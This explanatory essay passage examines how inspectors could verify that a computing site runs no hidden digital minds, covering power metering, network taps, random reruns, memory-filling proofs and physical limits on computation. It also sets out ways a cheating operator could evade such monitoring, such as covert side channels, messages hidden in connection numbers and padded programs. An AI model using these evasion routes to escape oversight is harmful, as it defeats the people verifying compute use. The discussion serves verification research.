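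A site meter would also have to detect the mind's computation against the rest of the site's load. In the simulations, the tracker still detected training that made up only a fifth of the AI load, or about 20,000 busy processors at the example site. A mind on one processor would make up a hundred-thousandth of the load and would lack the pauses in which many chips exchange results. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of a single A100 by only about 0.4 per cent.

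Kimpson's detector for undeclared work suits a welfare floor better because it doesn't need an example of the forbidden program. It flagged both hidden training and a hidden non-AI program as undeclared, and it might do the same for a mind whose pattern differed from everything on the community's list. But the verifier would need recordings of every declared workload, which was manageable for one language model with three activities. A community of thousands of people and minds would have far more workloads, and some of their patterns might change as the minds learned. Kimpson did not test the method with a longer list.

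Probes on every chip would also raise a privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical emissions to recover the design of neural networks and even reconstruct text that users had typed. A similar probe on a processor running a mind might reveal some of what the mind was thinking. The verifier could reduce the risk by analysing the readings inside a sealed device that reported only alarms.

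Even a perfect pattern detector could miss a simple violation. Suppose a community declares ten minds but secretly runs an eleventh, a copy of one of them, and mistreats it. The copy runs the same program as the original, so its power pattern may be almost the same, and nobody knows whether mistreatment would change the pattern. If the patterns matched, the detector would classify the copy's work as declared. The verifier could then find the copy only through the processor time it used, by checking whether the ten declared minds accounted for all the hours the processors had run.

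## Can declared work be shown to fill the machines?

A verifier can account for machine time instead of converting joules into operations. Suppose a processor was on for 24 hours, and the community can prove that its declared programs needed all 24. Then nothing else ran on that processor, whatever the power meter showed. Such a proof could limit hidden work much more tightly than power measurements alone. In the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, power measurements could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times a chip's capacity.

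The proof takes four steps. Before it knows which parts the verifier will check, the community commits to a record of what its machines did. The verifier picks parts at random. Trusted computers rerun them to see whether the results match the record. The verifier then works out how much machine time the confirmed work needed and subtracts it from the time the machines were on.

### Committing to a record

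*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the first three steps could work. The verifier puts network taps, which copy passing traffic, on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. The taps send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, which are short strings of digits calculated from the data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

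The community keeps the data. If the verifier later asks for the data behind a hash, the community cannot pass off an edited version as the original, because its hash would not match. The community also writes a manifest listing the jobs its machines ran and the hashes for each.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A glass splitter on the outgoing cable gives the community a copy of everything the tap sends, so it can check that only hashes leave. The data for a selected job go into a sealed room at the community's site, where at least three sets of computers rerun the job, one trusted by the community, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They release a result only if they agree. The verifier never reads the data, which may include the private conversations of people and minds.

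*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the boundary of a whole data centre. The device would also block some ways of hiding messages in ordinary traffic. For example, computers choose some random numbers when they open a connection, and a cheat could instead choose numbers that encode a message. The device would replace these with random numbers that both sides generate together. It is only a design so far, and the researchers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

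Cankaya and colleagues point out that taps at the boundary prevent the owner from getting the results of hidden work out, but do not directly prevent the work itself. This seriously hinders secretly training an AI model, which is of little use if it can never leave the building. But someone who wants to mistreat a mind may not need to get any results out.

Such a person might even be able to talk to the mind. A cheat could bypass the taps by sending signals through radio waves, sound or the power cables, and Cankaya thinks keeping these channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. One kilobit per second carries 125 characters of text every second, far more than anyone speaks in that time.

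### What random checks can rule out

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. If a check always exposes a false record, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 3,000 checks and one false record in a thousand, this is 1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or 95 per cent. If all 3,000 checks come back clean, the verifier can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false. Cankaya gives the limits for other numbers of checks:

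| Clean checks | Largest share of false records (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so the records can be very short. If each covers one second of one processor's time, rerunning 3,000 of them takes 50 minutes on one processor. The records should all cover the same amount of machine time, or a cheat could put its false claims in a few very large ones.

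At the example site, the declared program accounted for 48,000 processor-days a day when the verifier assumed that it ran at 50 per cent of peak speed. If 0.1 per cent of that work were falsely declared, it would hide 48 processor-days a day, enough to run 48 minds at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each. A community hiding one processor's work would need to falsify only one part in 48,000. A day's 3,000 checks would have a 6 per cent chance of catching it, but the chance would rise to 95 per cent after 48 days if the lying and the checks continued. By contrast, a power meter's systematic error hides the same amount of work however long the verifier waits.

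These figures apply only to false records. A mind could already be on a drive inside the building when the verifier installs the taps, and send nothing out. It would never cross a tapped cable, so it would have no hash. If the community also left it off the manifest, it could never be selected, like the eleventh workload.

The checks can still help to limit unreported work, because the community needs true records to explain its machine time. If the false share is at most *f*, then

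*unreported work* ≤ *time available* − *time explained* + *f* × *time explained*.

The site had 70,000 processors switched on, so the limit is 70,000 − 48,000 + 48 = 22,048 processor-days. Even perfect sampling would remove only the 48, leaving the 22,000 processor-days not covered by the work account.

### Running the work again

A matching rerun shows that the recorded program gives the recorded result. The verifier also needs to know that the community could not have produced the same record with less work. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that supposedly trains an AI model but instead loads finished results hidden in its data. A rerun would load the same results and match the record.

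Baker and colleagues suggest several countermeasures to forged records, such as starting the program from random values and processing its data in random order. The verifier could also supply a number that affects the output, which would prove that the community did the work after receiving it. Researchers have done only limited experiments on such defences, and nobody can rule out attacks that the defences were not designed for. Baker and colleagues also list compute accounting as a countermeasure, because a community with no spare machine time cannot use much of it to forge records. But the account depends on the records being genuine, so neither check is fully independent of the other.

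Rerunning AI work often gives slightly different numbers, even when everyone is honest. Chips round each result to a limited number of digits, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. If a verifier accepts approximate matches, a cheat can to some extent change the program or hide messages in the last few digits.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of this variation is avoidable. He ran language models repeatedly on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified software. The results were identical to the last bit as long as the runs used the same chip model, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together). Different chips of the same model gave the same results.

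The exception was a routine in some compressed models that let parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finished. Batch size is the only condition that has to match and that changes while a model is running, so an operator would need to log just one extra number per batch. Earlier methods that made results independent of the batch size slowed the work by about 20 per cent.

The verifier does not need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip. He tested it mostly on separate parts of one small language model, and also on one complete pass through it.

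These results are for language models. For a physics simulation, Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning the stretch between two saved states, and a verifier could check a brain emulation in the same way. Saving the states might take a lot of storage. The coarsest emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap needs 50 terabytes of memory, so saving its full state once an hour would produce 1,200 terabytes a day for each mind.

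Rerunning a mind to check its record also raises a moral problem. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, the mind would live through the recorded period again on each set of computers used for the check. The verifier would also repeat any mistreatment in the record. With one-second records, 3,000 checks on three sets of computers would create two and a half hours of extra experience. That may be acceptable, but it is a reason to keep the records short and the checks few.

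Alternatively, the community could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data. These proofs are very slow to produce at present. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself needs about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, which the chip could do in a fifth of a second at full speed. A large site could still produce proofs for a small sample of its work, but a mind in that sample would probably still have to be run again, because building the proof means repeating the calculation.

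### From confirmed work to machine time

The fourth step is the weakest. It uses the work account's method, which Baker and colleagues call Option A: divide the declared operations by the peak rate times an assumed utilisation. Any error in the assumed utilisation becomes an error in the explained time. The declared program at the example site performed 24,000 processor-days' worth of operations. If the verifier assumes a utilisation of 50 per cent, it accepts 48,000 processor-days as explained, whatever the true figure is:

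| True utilisation | Time the work really took | Effect on the account |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60,000 processor-days | 12,000 honest processor-days look suspicious |
| 50% | 48,000 | None |
| 51% | 47,059 | 941 processor-days are free for hidden work |
| 60% | 40,000 | 8,000 processor-days are free for hidden work |

In the last two rows, the community can fill the spare time with undeclared work and the account will still balance exactly. An error of one percentage point in the utilisation can hide up to 941 minds at 10<sup>15</sup>. To keep the error below one processor, the verifier would have to know the utilisation to within about 0.001 percentage points.

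Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilisation from records of similar work or, for more precision, from a theoretical model of the program and the chips. They expect that significant errors may remain. They also recommend watching for changes in the pattern of power use, because a new algorithm that ran faster than the verifier thought possible might cause them. No records of similar work exist for digital minds, and the community's own programmers would probably know the most about how efficiently a mind could run.

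The peak rate can be wrong too, especially if the chipmaker is helping the community cheat. The verifier could compare the chips with others whose speed it knows. For a more precise figure, it could strip a few chips layer by layer under a microscope and work out how many operations their circuits can do per clock cycle.

A dishonest community could also exaggerate the number of operations in its declared work. It might submit a program containing long calculations whose results are never used, then skip them when it runs the program itself. The verifier's rerun would include the useless calculations and give the right answer, so the verifier would credit the community with machine time it had spent on something else. Baker and colleagues propose that software and AI models search the code for such calculations, but they consider this trick harder to prevent than other ways of inflating the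 total.

Baker and colleagues would look for duplicate records and allow only a few, to stop a community from claiming the same work twice. They reason that an efficient operator saves a result instead of calculating it again. That rule suits AI companies better than communities of minds. Two identical minds with identical experiences would honestly produce duplicate records, and the second mind would deserve as much protection as the first.

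Undeclared work could be hidden less obviously in a batch of declared requests. When a language model generates text, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so adding one more request to a batch may take hardly any extra time. If ten declared minds shared a model this way, an undeclared eleventh might fit into almost the same machine time.

Exact reruns could help, because the rounding usually changes when the batch size does. If the community declared a batch of ten but ran eleven, the declared minds' results would normally differ from those of the rerun in their last digits. But Cankaya found exceptions, where the rounding would not reveal an extra mind. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results when the model was generating text, and the batch size made no difference when it was reading prompts of more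 than about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

In the system overview, Cankaya suggests that reruns could also show how fully the declared work used the chips, since the rounding reflects the batch size, the software and how the work was divided. The verifier could use this to simulate the site's processors and memory, then compare the simulation with the amount of work the site produced. This might replace the assumed utilisation with something closer to a measurement. So far it is only a brief proposal, and Cankaya says other researchers are still working on it.

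The simplest improvement would be for the community to switch off the 10,000 processors that were on without declared work. If it needs to keep them ready, the verifier could give them a timed calculation that they can finish on time only if nothing else is running, though at 700 watts each this would waste up to 7 MW. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether computing effort and memory behaviour can show how heavily someone is using a chip when the verifier cannot trust the chip's own readings.

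### Filling the memory

A program needs memory as well as processor time, so the verifier can try to use up the memory instead. It sends the machine enough random data to fill all its free memory, then requests the contents of randomly chosen positions. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns the correct contents every time has no room for anything else, provided that the data are in its own memory.

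The verifier checks this by timing the answers. According to Cankaya, a server can read its own working memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Fetching the data from another server adds 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, and even a very fast drive takes about 3,000. On a carefully tuned connection, the delay from using another server would be about ten times the random variation in timing.

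Sending that much data is slow, so the machine could instead generate it from a short key. But it might then keep only the key and recalculate whatever the verifier asked for. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) analyses a scheme in which the machine calculates a long output from a random starting value, stores it and answers questions about random positions. The scheme's security depends on the calculation taking many successive steps, so that a machine that discarded the output could not recreate it in time.

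A memory check that covers the whole machine interrupts the declared work. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. The community would have to save its declared minds elsewhere and reload them afterwards. The check would also erase any hidden mind on the machine, and unless the community had a copy, the verifier would have destroyed the mind it was trying to protect.

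The check also gives no evidence about what the machine did beforehand. To limit hidden work over time, the verifier would have to keep the memory full while the declared programs run. Baker and colleagues suggest that a tap might confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds particular data, such as random numbers or a declared model's parameters. In principle, the verifier could leave the declared program in place, ask questions about its data, and fill the rest of the memory with random numbers. Cankaya lists as an open problem how to do this while letting the machines run mostly as normal.

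Some memory always goes unchecked. *Memory Wipes*, a report on early experiments by the engineering company Amodo, notes that parts of Nvidia's GB200 system cannot be wiped because they hold things like drivers and keys. If one gigabyte of each processor's 100 gigabytes could not be checked at the example site, the 100,000 processors would have 100 terabytes of unchecked memory in total, enough for two brain emulations of the coarsest kind. Memory checks would therefore be a strong safeguard if minds need as much memory as brain emulations do, but a weak one if a mind could fit into a gigabyte.

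Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a timing probe on the network distinguished one server's memory from another's. Most earlier methods needed a probe right beside the memory, so a very large number of probes would have to be installed. The overview also lists a study called "Computational accounting", which fills all the memory with the verifier's data and sets a deadline for answering questions about random positions in it. Cankaya says the study is due to be published soon and reports no results from it.

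The theory is also at an early stage. The LessWrong post *notes on software based compute usage verification* tries to define when such a scheme is secure. Its first definition, which the post calls a bit too restrictive, requires that a machine doing anything other than its assigned computation be caught with at least a certain probability. The post's simplest model does not account for the owner moving data or work to another device.

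According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo rates adversarial testing, in which people try to defeat a method, among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid Computing has an interest in reporting this because it is building a site for such tests, but Baker and colleagues noted the same gap.

### A mind inside a declared program

Even if the records are true, every rerun matches to the last bit, and the declared programs account for every second of machine time, a declared program could contain an undeclared mind. The account would still balance, and a rerun would reproduce the mind too.

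If the community deliberately put a mind in a declared program, inspectors might find it by reading the code. For example, if a weather model contained a separate mind unrelated to the weather, removing that code would leave the forecasts unchanged, giving inspectors reason to ask what it was for. Baker and colleagues propose checks that could help. For AI training, they would require the code to have the standard structure, with separate parts that measure the model's error, calculate how to reduce it and adjust the model. They would also trace samples of the data to their origin. The verifier could keep programs under seal and re-examine them when better methods exist, which might deter a community that expected to be found out later.

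These checks work much less well when the mind does something useful. If an AI predicts someone's behaviour with a model so detailed that it is a person, the model would not look like padding, because removing it would make the predictions worse. The code would also have the standard structure, because the model of the person would be in the AI's learned parameters, and the same code can run parameters that represent very different things.

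Inspectors would therefore need an explanation of what a program's parameters and changing internal states represent, and a test for which of the processes they describe are minds with a welfare to protect. Baker and colleagues' methods check whether a program is the one the community declared, and were not designed for either task. The forgetful inspector that Bostrom and Shulman imagine would solve the privacy problem, but somebody would still have to tell it how to recognize such minds.

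The work account can at least help inspectors decide which programs to examine first. If a human-scale mind needs at least 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, a bookkeeping program that averages 10<sup>9</sup> could give such a mind less than an hour of experience a year. A weather model that fully uses 1,000 of the site's processors could contain 100,000 such minds running in real time.

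## Do physical laws cap computation whatever the technology?

The limits calculated so far depend on knowing the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues could calculate how many hidden operations the spare energy allowed only because they had measured how little energy an A100 chip needs per operation. A community might instead build a machine that inspectors have never seen, and inspectors could not infer its operations per joule from measurements of Nvidia chips. They could still set a limit if physics fixed a minimum energy per operation for every possible machine. The closest thing to such a law applies only to erasing information, which a computer can in principle avoid.

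### The least heat for one erased bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that every computer must give off a certain minimum of heat for each bit of information it erases. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 regardless of its previous value. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why this produces heat. The laws of motion never bring two different starting states of an isolated system to the same end state, so the difference between a 0 and a 1 must be preserved somewhere. Unless the computer just moves that information to another bit, it passes into the random motion of molecules, which increases the disorder of the surroundings and appears as heat.

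The amount follows from two general laws, as Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, show. Entropy measures disorder, and a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per degree). Erasing the bit removes that entropy from the memory. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, which gives

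*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

Energy is conserved, so somebody has to supply this heat as work. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) the minimum is

1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit.

The electricity meter at the example site could miss 0.5 MW. At the Landauer limit, that much power can erase

500,000 ÷ (2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> bits per second.

A machine that runs on 0.5 MW and sheds its heat at 300 kelvin can sustain at most about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> bit erasures per second, whatever it is made of. If a mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and each operation erases one bit, this limit allows 170 billion hidden minds. The site's own processors could run about 700 on the same power.

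The difference between those numbers reflects how far present hardware is from the limit:

| Machine | Energy per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Example processor | 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules | 240 million |
| Human brain, at 20 watts and 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules | 7 million |
| One bit erased at the limit | 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules | 1 |

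These multiples exaggerate the room for improvement, because an arithmetic operation in an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the processor uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy, and the 0.5 MW could support at most 170 million minds, which is still a very loose limit. The limit could become tighter in practice if chips keep improving. At the 1.6-fold yearly improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, chips would reach it in about 26 years if each operation erases 1,000 bits, or 41 years if it erases one, though the trend may not last that long.

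### What colder surroundings change

The limit is proportional to temperature. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit takes only 4 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules, about a seventieth of the cost at 300 kelvin. A community can't gain from this by refrigerating its computers, however. A refrigerator that moves heat from 4.2 kelvin to surroundings at 300 kelvin needs at least

(300 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2 ≈ 70 joules of work for every joule it removes.

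Including the refrigerator's work brings the energy needed per bit back to 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, and real refrigerators need several times the ideal amount of work. For a verifier who meters the whole site, the relevant temperature is the one at which heat finally leaves the site.

The same correction applies to a result that physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem announced in October 2026, because their estimate leaves out refrigeration. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, they estimated that erasing a memory bit made from a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor could take about five times the Landauer limit for 4.2 kelvin. The experiment could not erase a bit, so the estimate comes from simulations based on measurements of a whirlpool rocking back and forth. One of the three peer reviewers opposed the final version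 of the paper.

At a naturally cold site where heat leaves at −50 °C, a computer can erase 35 per cent more bits with the same power than at 27 °C. In space, it could radiate its heat at 10 kelvin and erase 30 times as many. But a surface that cold gives off only about 0.6 milliwatts per square metre, so radiating 0.5 MW would take a radiator of nearly 900 square kilometres, which would be hard to hide.

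### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off *kT* ln 2 of heat. Lloyd notes that this turned out to be false, because many operations lose no information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output can work out the input. AND does lose information, because it gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an output of 0 could have come from any of the three other pairs of inputs.

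A computer could avoid the loss by keeping a record of every step. Landauer thought this was a dead end because the records would soon fill the memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the records without erasing them. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every record to its blank starting state.

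This requires operations that can run backwards. One is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

Suppose a computer has to work out whether bits *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1. It has two blank scratch bits, *s* and *t*, and a blank bit for the answer:

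| Step | *a*, *b*, *c* | *s* | *t* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute: flip *s* if *a* and *b* are both 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute: flip *t* if *s* and *c* are both 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy: flip the answer if *t* is 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncompute: flip *t* if *s* and *c* are both 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncompute: flip *s* if *a* and *b* are both 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

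An ordinary computer would clear *s* and *t* by erasing them. Here they return to 0 because the last two steps undo the first two, whatever the values of *a*, *b* and *c*. A calculation with a billion steps could likewise end with only its inputs and its answer. Storing the answer requires a blank bit, and blanking a used bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. The minimum energy therefore depends on how much information the computer keeps and later erases, not on the number of steps.

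The figure of 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> therefore limits erasures but not operations. Suppose a mind's state is one gigabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, and each operation adds one bit to the record. With 100 gigabytes of spare memory, the computer can run for 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations before the record is full. It then copies the mind's new state, runs backwards to clear the record, and erases the old state. That is one erasure for every 100 forward operations, so the same power could support 100 times as many operations. Ten times as much spare memory would increase the number of operations another tenfold.

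Running a mind backwards might add to its experience, as rerunning it to check its record might, though nobody knows whether a backward run contains any experience. If it does, a mind on a machine that runs it backwards would go through every moment twice, and the amount of experience per operation would differ from the figure the verifier had assumed.

### What reversibility costs

Uncomputing makes a calculation take about twice as long. Bennett showed in 1989 how to trade time against memory, and later researchers have reduced both. The circuits also get bigger. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones, lists extra lines, unwanted outputs and the work of uncomputing among the overheads.

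Existing transistors would waste energy even if a program erased nothing. An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and then dumps the charge, losing far more than *kT* ln 2. An "adiabatic" chip changes its voltages gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply. The charge needs a path back, and *RENESIS* points out that it has one only if the circuit uncomputes its state. An irreversible step in such a circuit therefore loses the wire's whole switching energy.

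Even a perfectly reversible chip has something like friction. Bennett and colleagues explain that the entropy each operation produces is inversely proportional to the time it takes. At half speed, each operation dissipates half as much energy and the chip does half as many per second, so its power falls to a quarter. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley, who worked out the relation between heat and speed at Cambridge in 2022, making the same point about slowing a chip's clock. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed with half the power.

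If *N* identical chips share *F* operations per second equally, their total power is

*P* = *aF*<sup>2</sup>/*N*,

where *a* depends on how well engineers have built the chips. Rearranging gives the most work that a hidden power supply could support:

*F* = √(*PN*/*a*).

If a reversible chip matched the example processor's speed and power at full load, about 700 of them would use 0.5 MW. Running 70,000 of them at a tenth of full speed would also use about 0.5 MW but do ten times as much work. A community that did this would need a hundred times as many chips, which would make it easier to catch by counting processors.

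Slowing down indefinitely does not help, because errors accumulate while the machine waits. A reversible computer has to correct them, and discarding an error means erasing a bit. If errors occur at a steady rate, the energy cost of an operation that takes time *t* is roughly

*energy per operation* = *f*/*t* + *et*,

where *f* measures friction and *e* measures the cost of errors. The cost is lowest at *t* = √(*f*/*e*), where it equals 2√(*fe*). This is a real floor for any particular machine, but a better-built machine has a smaller *f* and *e*, so it gives the verifier no figure that holds for all of them. At one error in every 10<sup>15</sup> operations, a mind that needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would make one error a second. Correcting it at 300 kelvin would take at least 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, far too little for any site meter to register.

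### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

No reversible processor comes close to these ideals. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything large enough to sell.

DeBenedictis, who runs a small computing company, blames the power supply. On every cycle, an adiabatic chip draws energy from an inductor, a type of coil, and returns it, but ordinary inductors lose too much of that energy. He proposes superconducting inductors that store more energy in less space. He estimates that one layer of them would be enough for Horse Ridge, a small chip that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvin, but that an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds.

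The London company Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded, has made the most progress. In May 2025 the company said early tests showed that it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but Kahn (2025) reported that nobody had independently verified this. In an August test, its test chip, Ice River, used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself. The logic consisted of simple circuits such as adders, and Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately left them unoptimised.

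DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because it is slow. If a 30 per cent saving carried over to the example processors, the missing 0.5 MW could run about 1,000 of them instead of 700. The A100 showed a larger change when Kimpson and colleagues varied only the data it processed.

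A mature reversible chip would also complicate metering. DeBenedictis notes that about as much power flows into a reversible chip's logic as into an ordinary chip's, and the saving occurs between the mains and the recycling supply. A probe between the recycling supply and the logic could therefore detect activity that a meter on the building's cable would mostly miss. If the supply is on the chip, as in Ice River, there is nowhere outside the chip to attach that probe.

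### Limits that apply to reversible computers too

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change, including a computer that erases nothing. For a computer to take a step, it has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a time of at least

*t* ≥ *h*/4*E*,

where *h* is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds) and *E* is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have.

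The proof is short. A quantum state is a mixture of components with energies *E<sub>n</sub>* and weights *p<sub>n</sub>* that add up to 1. After time *t*, its overlap with the starting state is

*S*(*t*) = Σ *p<sub>n</sub>* [cos(2π*E<sub>n</sub>t*/*h*) − *i* sin(2π*E<sub>n</sub>t*/*h*)],

and the two states are fully distinguishable only when *S*(*t*) = 0. The cosines and the sines must then each add up to zero. For any *x* that is not negative, cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Applying this to every component and adding up, with the sines cancelling out, gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, which rearranges to the bound.

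That is the shortest time for a single change. A system going through a long series of different states can manage only half that rate, 2*E*/*h* steps per second, or about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> for each joule. The machine holds this energy and does not use it up by computing. At that rate, a mind that needs 10<sup>15</sup> steps per second would require 3 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, roughly the energy of one photon of orange light. A power meter does not measure this energy, because a machine could hold it indefinitely without drawing current.

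Mass is energy, by *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, so the bound gives a maximum speed for a computer of any mass. Lloyd calculated that one kilogram could perform at most 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. He used the rate for a single change, so the figure for a long calculation would be half that. Reaching this limit would require converting the whole computer into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory in that state to a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second.

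Later work has refined these limits, but they are still not useful to an inspector. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies exactly which systems can reach the bound. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity tightens Lloyd's figure a thousandfold for parallel computers and a billionfold for serial ones.

Memory has a limit as well. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

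*I* = 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits,

where *ħ* is *h*/2π and *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram within a radius of five centimetres, that is about 10<sup>42</sup> bits. A kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit per nucleus would hold only about 10<sup>25</sup>, but the coarsest brain emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap needs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, so even this would be enough memory for 25 billion minds.

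The speed limits are just as loose when expressed in minds that each need 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second:

| Basis for the limit | What the verifier has measured | Most operations per second | Minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present processors | 0.5 MW unaccounted for | 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 700 |
| Landauer limit, if each operation erases one bit | 0.5 MW unaccounted for | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 170 billion |
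| Ordinary matter | 1 kg of unknown equipment | 10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Margolus–Levitin bound | 1 kg of unknown equipment | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>35</sup> |

Only the first row gives a number that an inspector could act on, and that number depends on what engineers can build today. The verifier could make the estimate more cautious by assuming that hidden machines are, for example, ten times as efficient as the best known ones, which would allow 7,000 minds to run on 0.5 MW. A community would find it hard to get that far ahead of the world's chipmakers in secret, so the assumption may be reasonable for now. But the verifier could not prove the assumption from physics and would have to revise it whenever the technology improved.

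### Is energy worth more if a community saves it?

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, so a joule might support more computation in a colder future. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) uses this to suggest that we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations have gathered their resources and gone dormant until the universe cools. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

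The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin. It will cool as the universe expands, reaching a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule of energy would then be enough to erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass, converted to energy and used then, would power more computation than burning the entire observable universe today. They accept that reversible computers would need far less energy, but argue that even those computers must erase bits to create new memory and correct errors.

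The gain from waiting for the universe to cool would be smaller in practice, because a computer's own heat keeps it warmer than its surroundings. Below about 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The universe will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation might sensibly start computing then. The same amount of energy would support roughly 300 million times as much computation as it does now.

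Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied that the argument is mistaken about thermodynamics because it assumes that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the radiation of space. Entropy can go into anything that is not yet as disordered as its energy allows, and the present universe is full of such things. Erasing one bit of memory uses up one bit of this spare capacity for disorder, called negentropy, at any time and whatever the temperature of space.

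Suppose, for example, that two tanks each hold a tonne of water, one at 350 kelvin and the other at 290. An engine running on the temperature difference can power a device that erases bits and puts the entropy into the cooler tank, until both tanks reach 320 kelvin. The total energy in the tanks has not changed, but their entropy has risen by about 37,000 joules per kelvin. Dividing by *k* ln 2 gives 3.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> erased bits, a number that does not depend on how cold space is. At 10<sup>15</sup> erasures per second, that would run one mind for more than 120,000 years.

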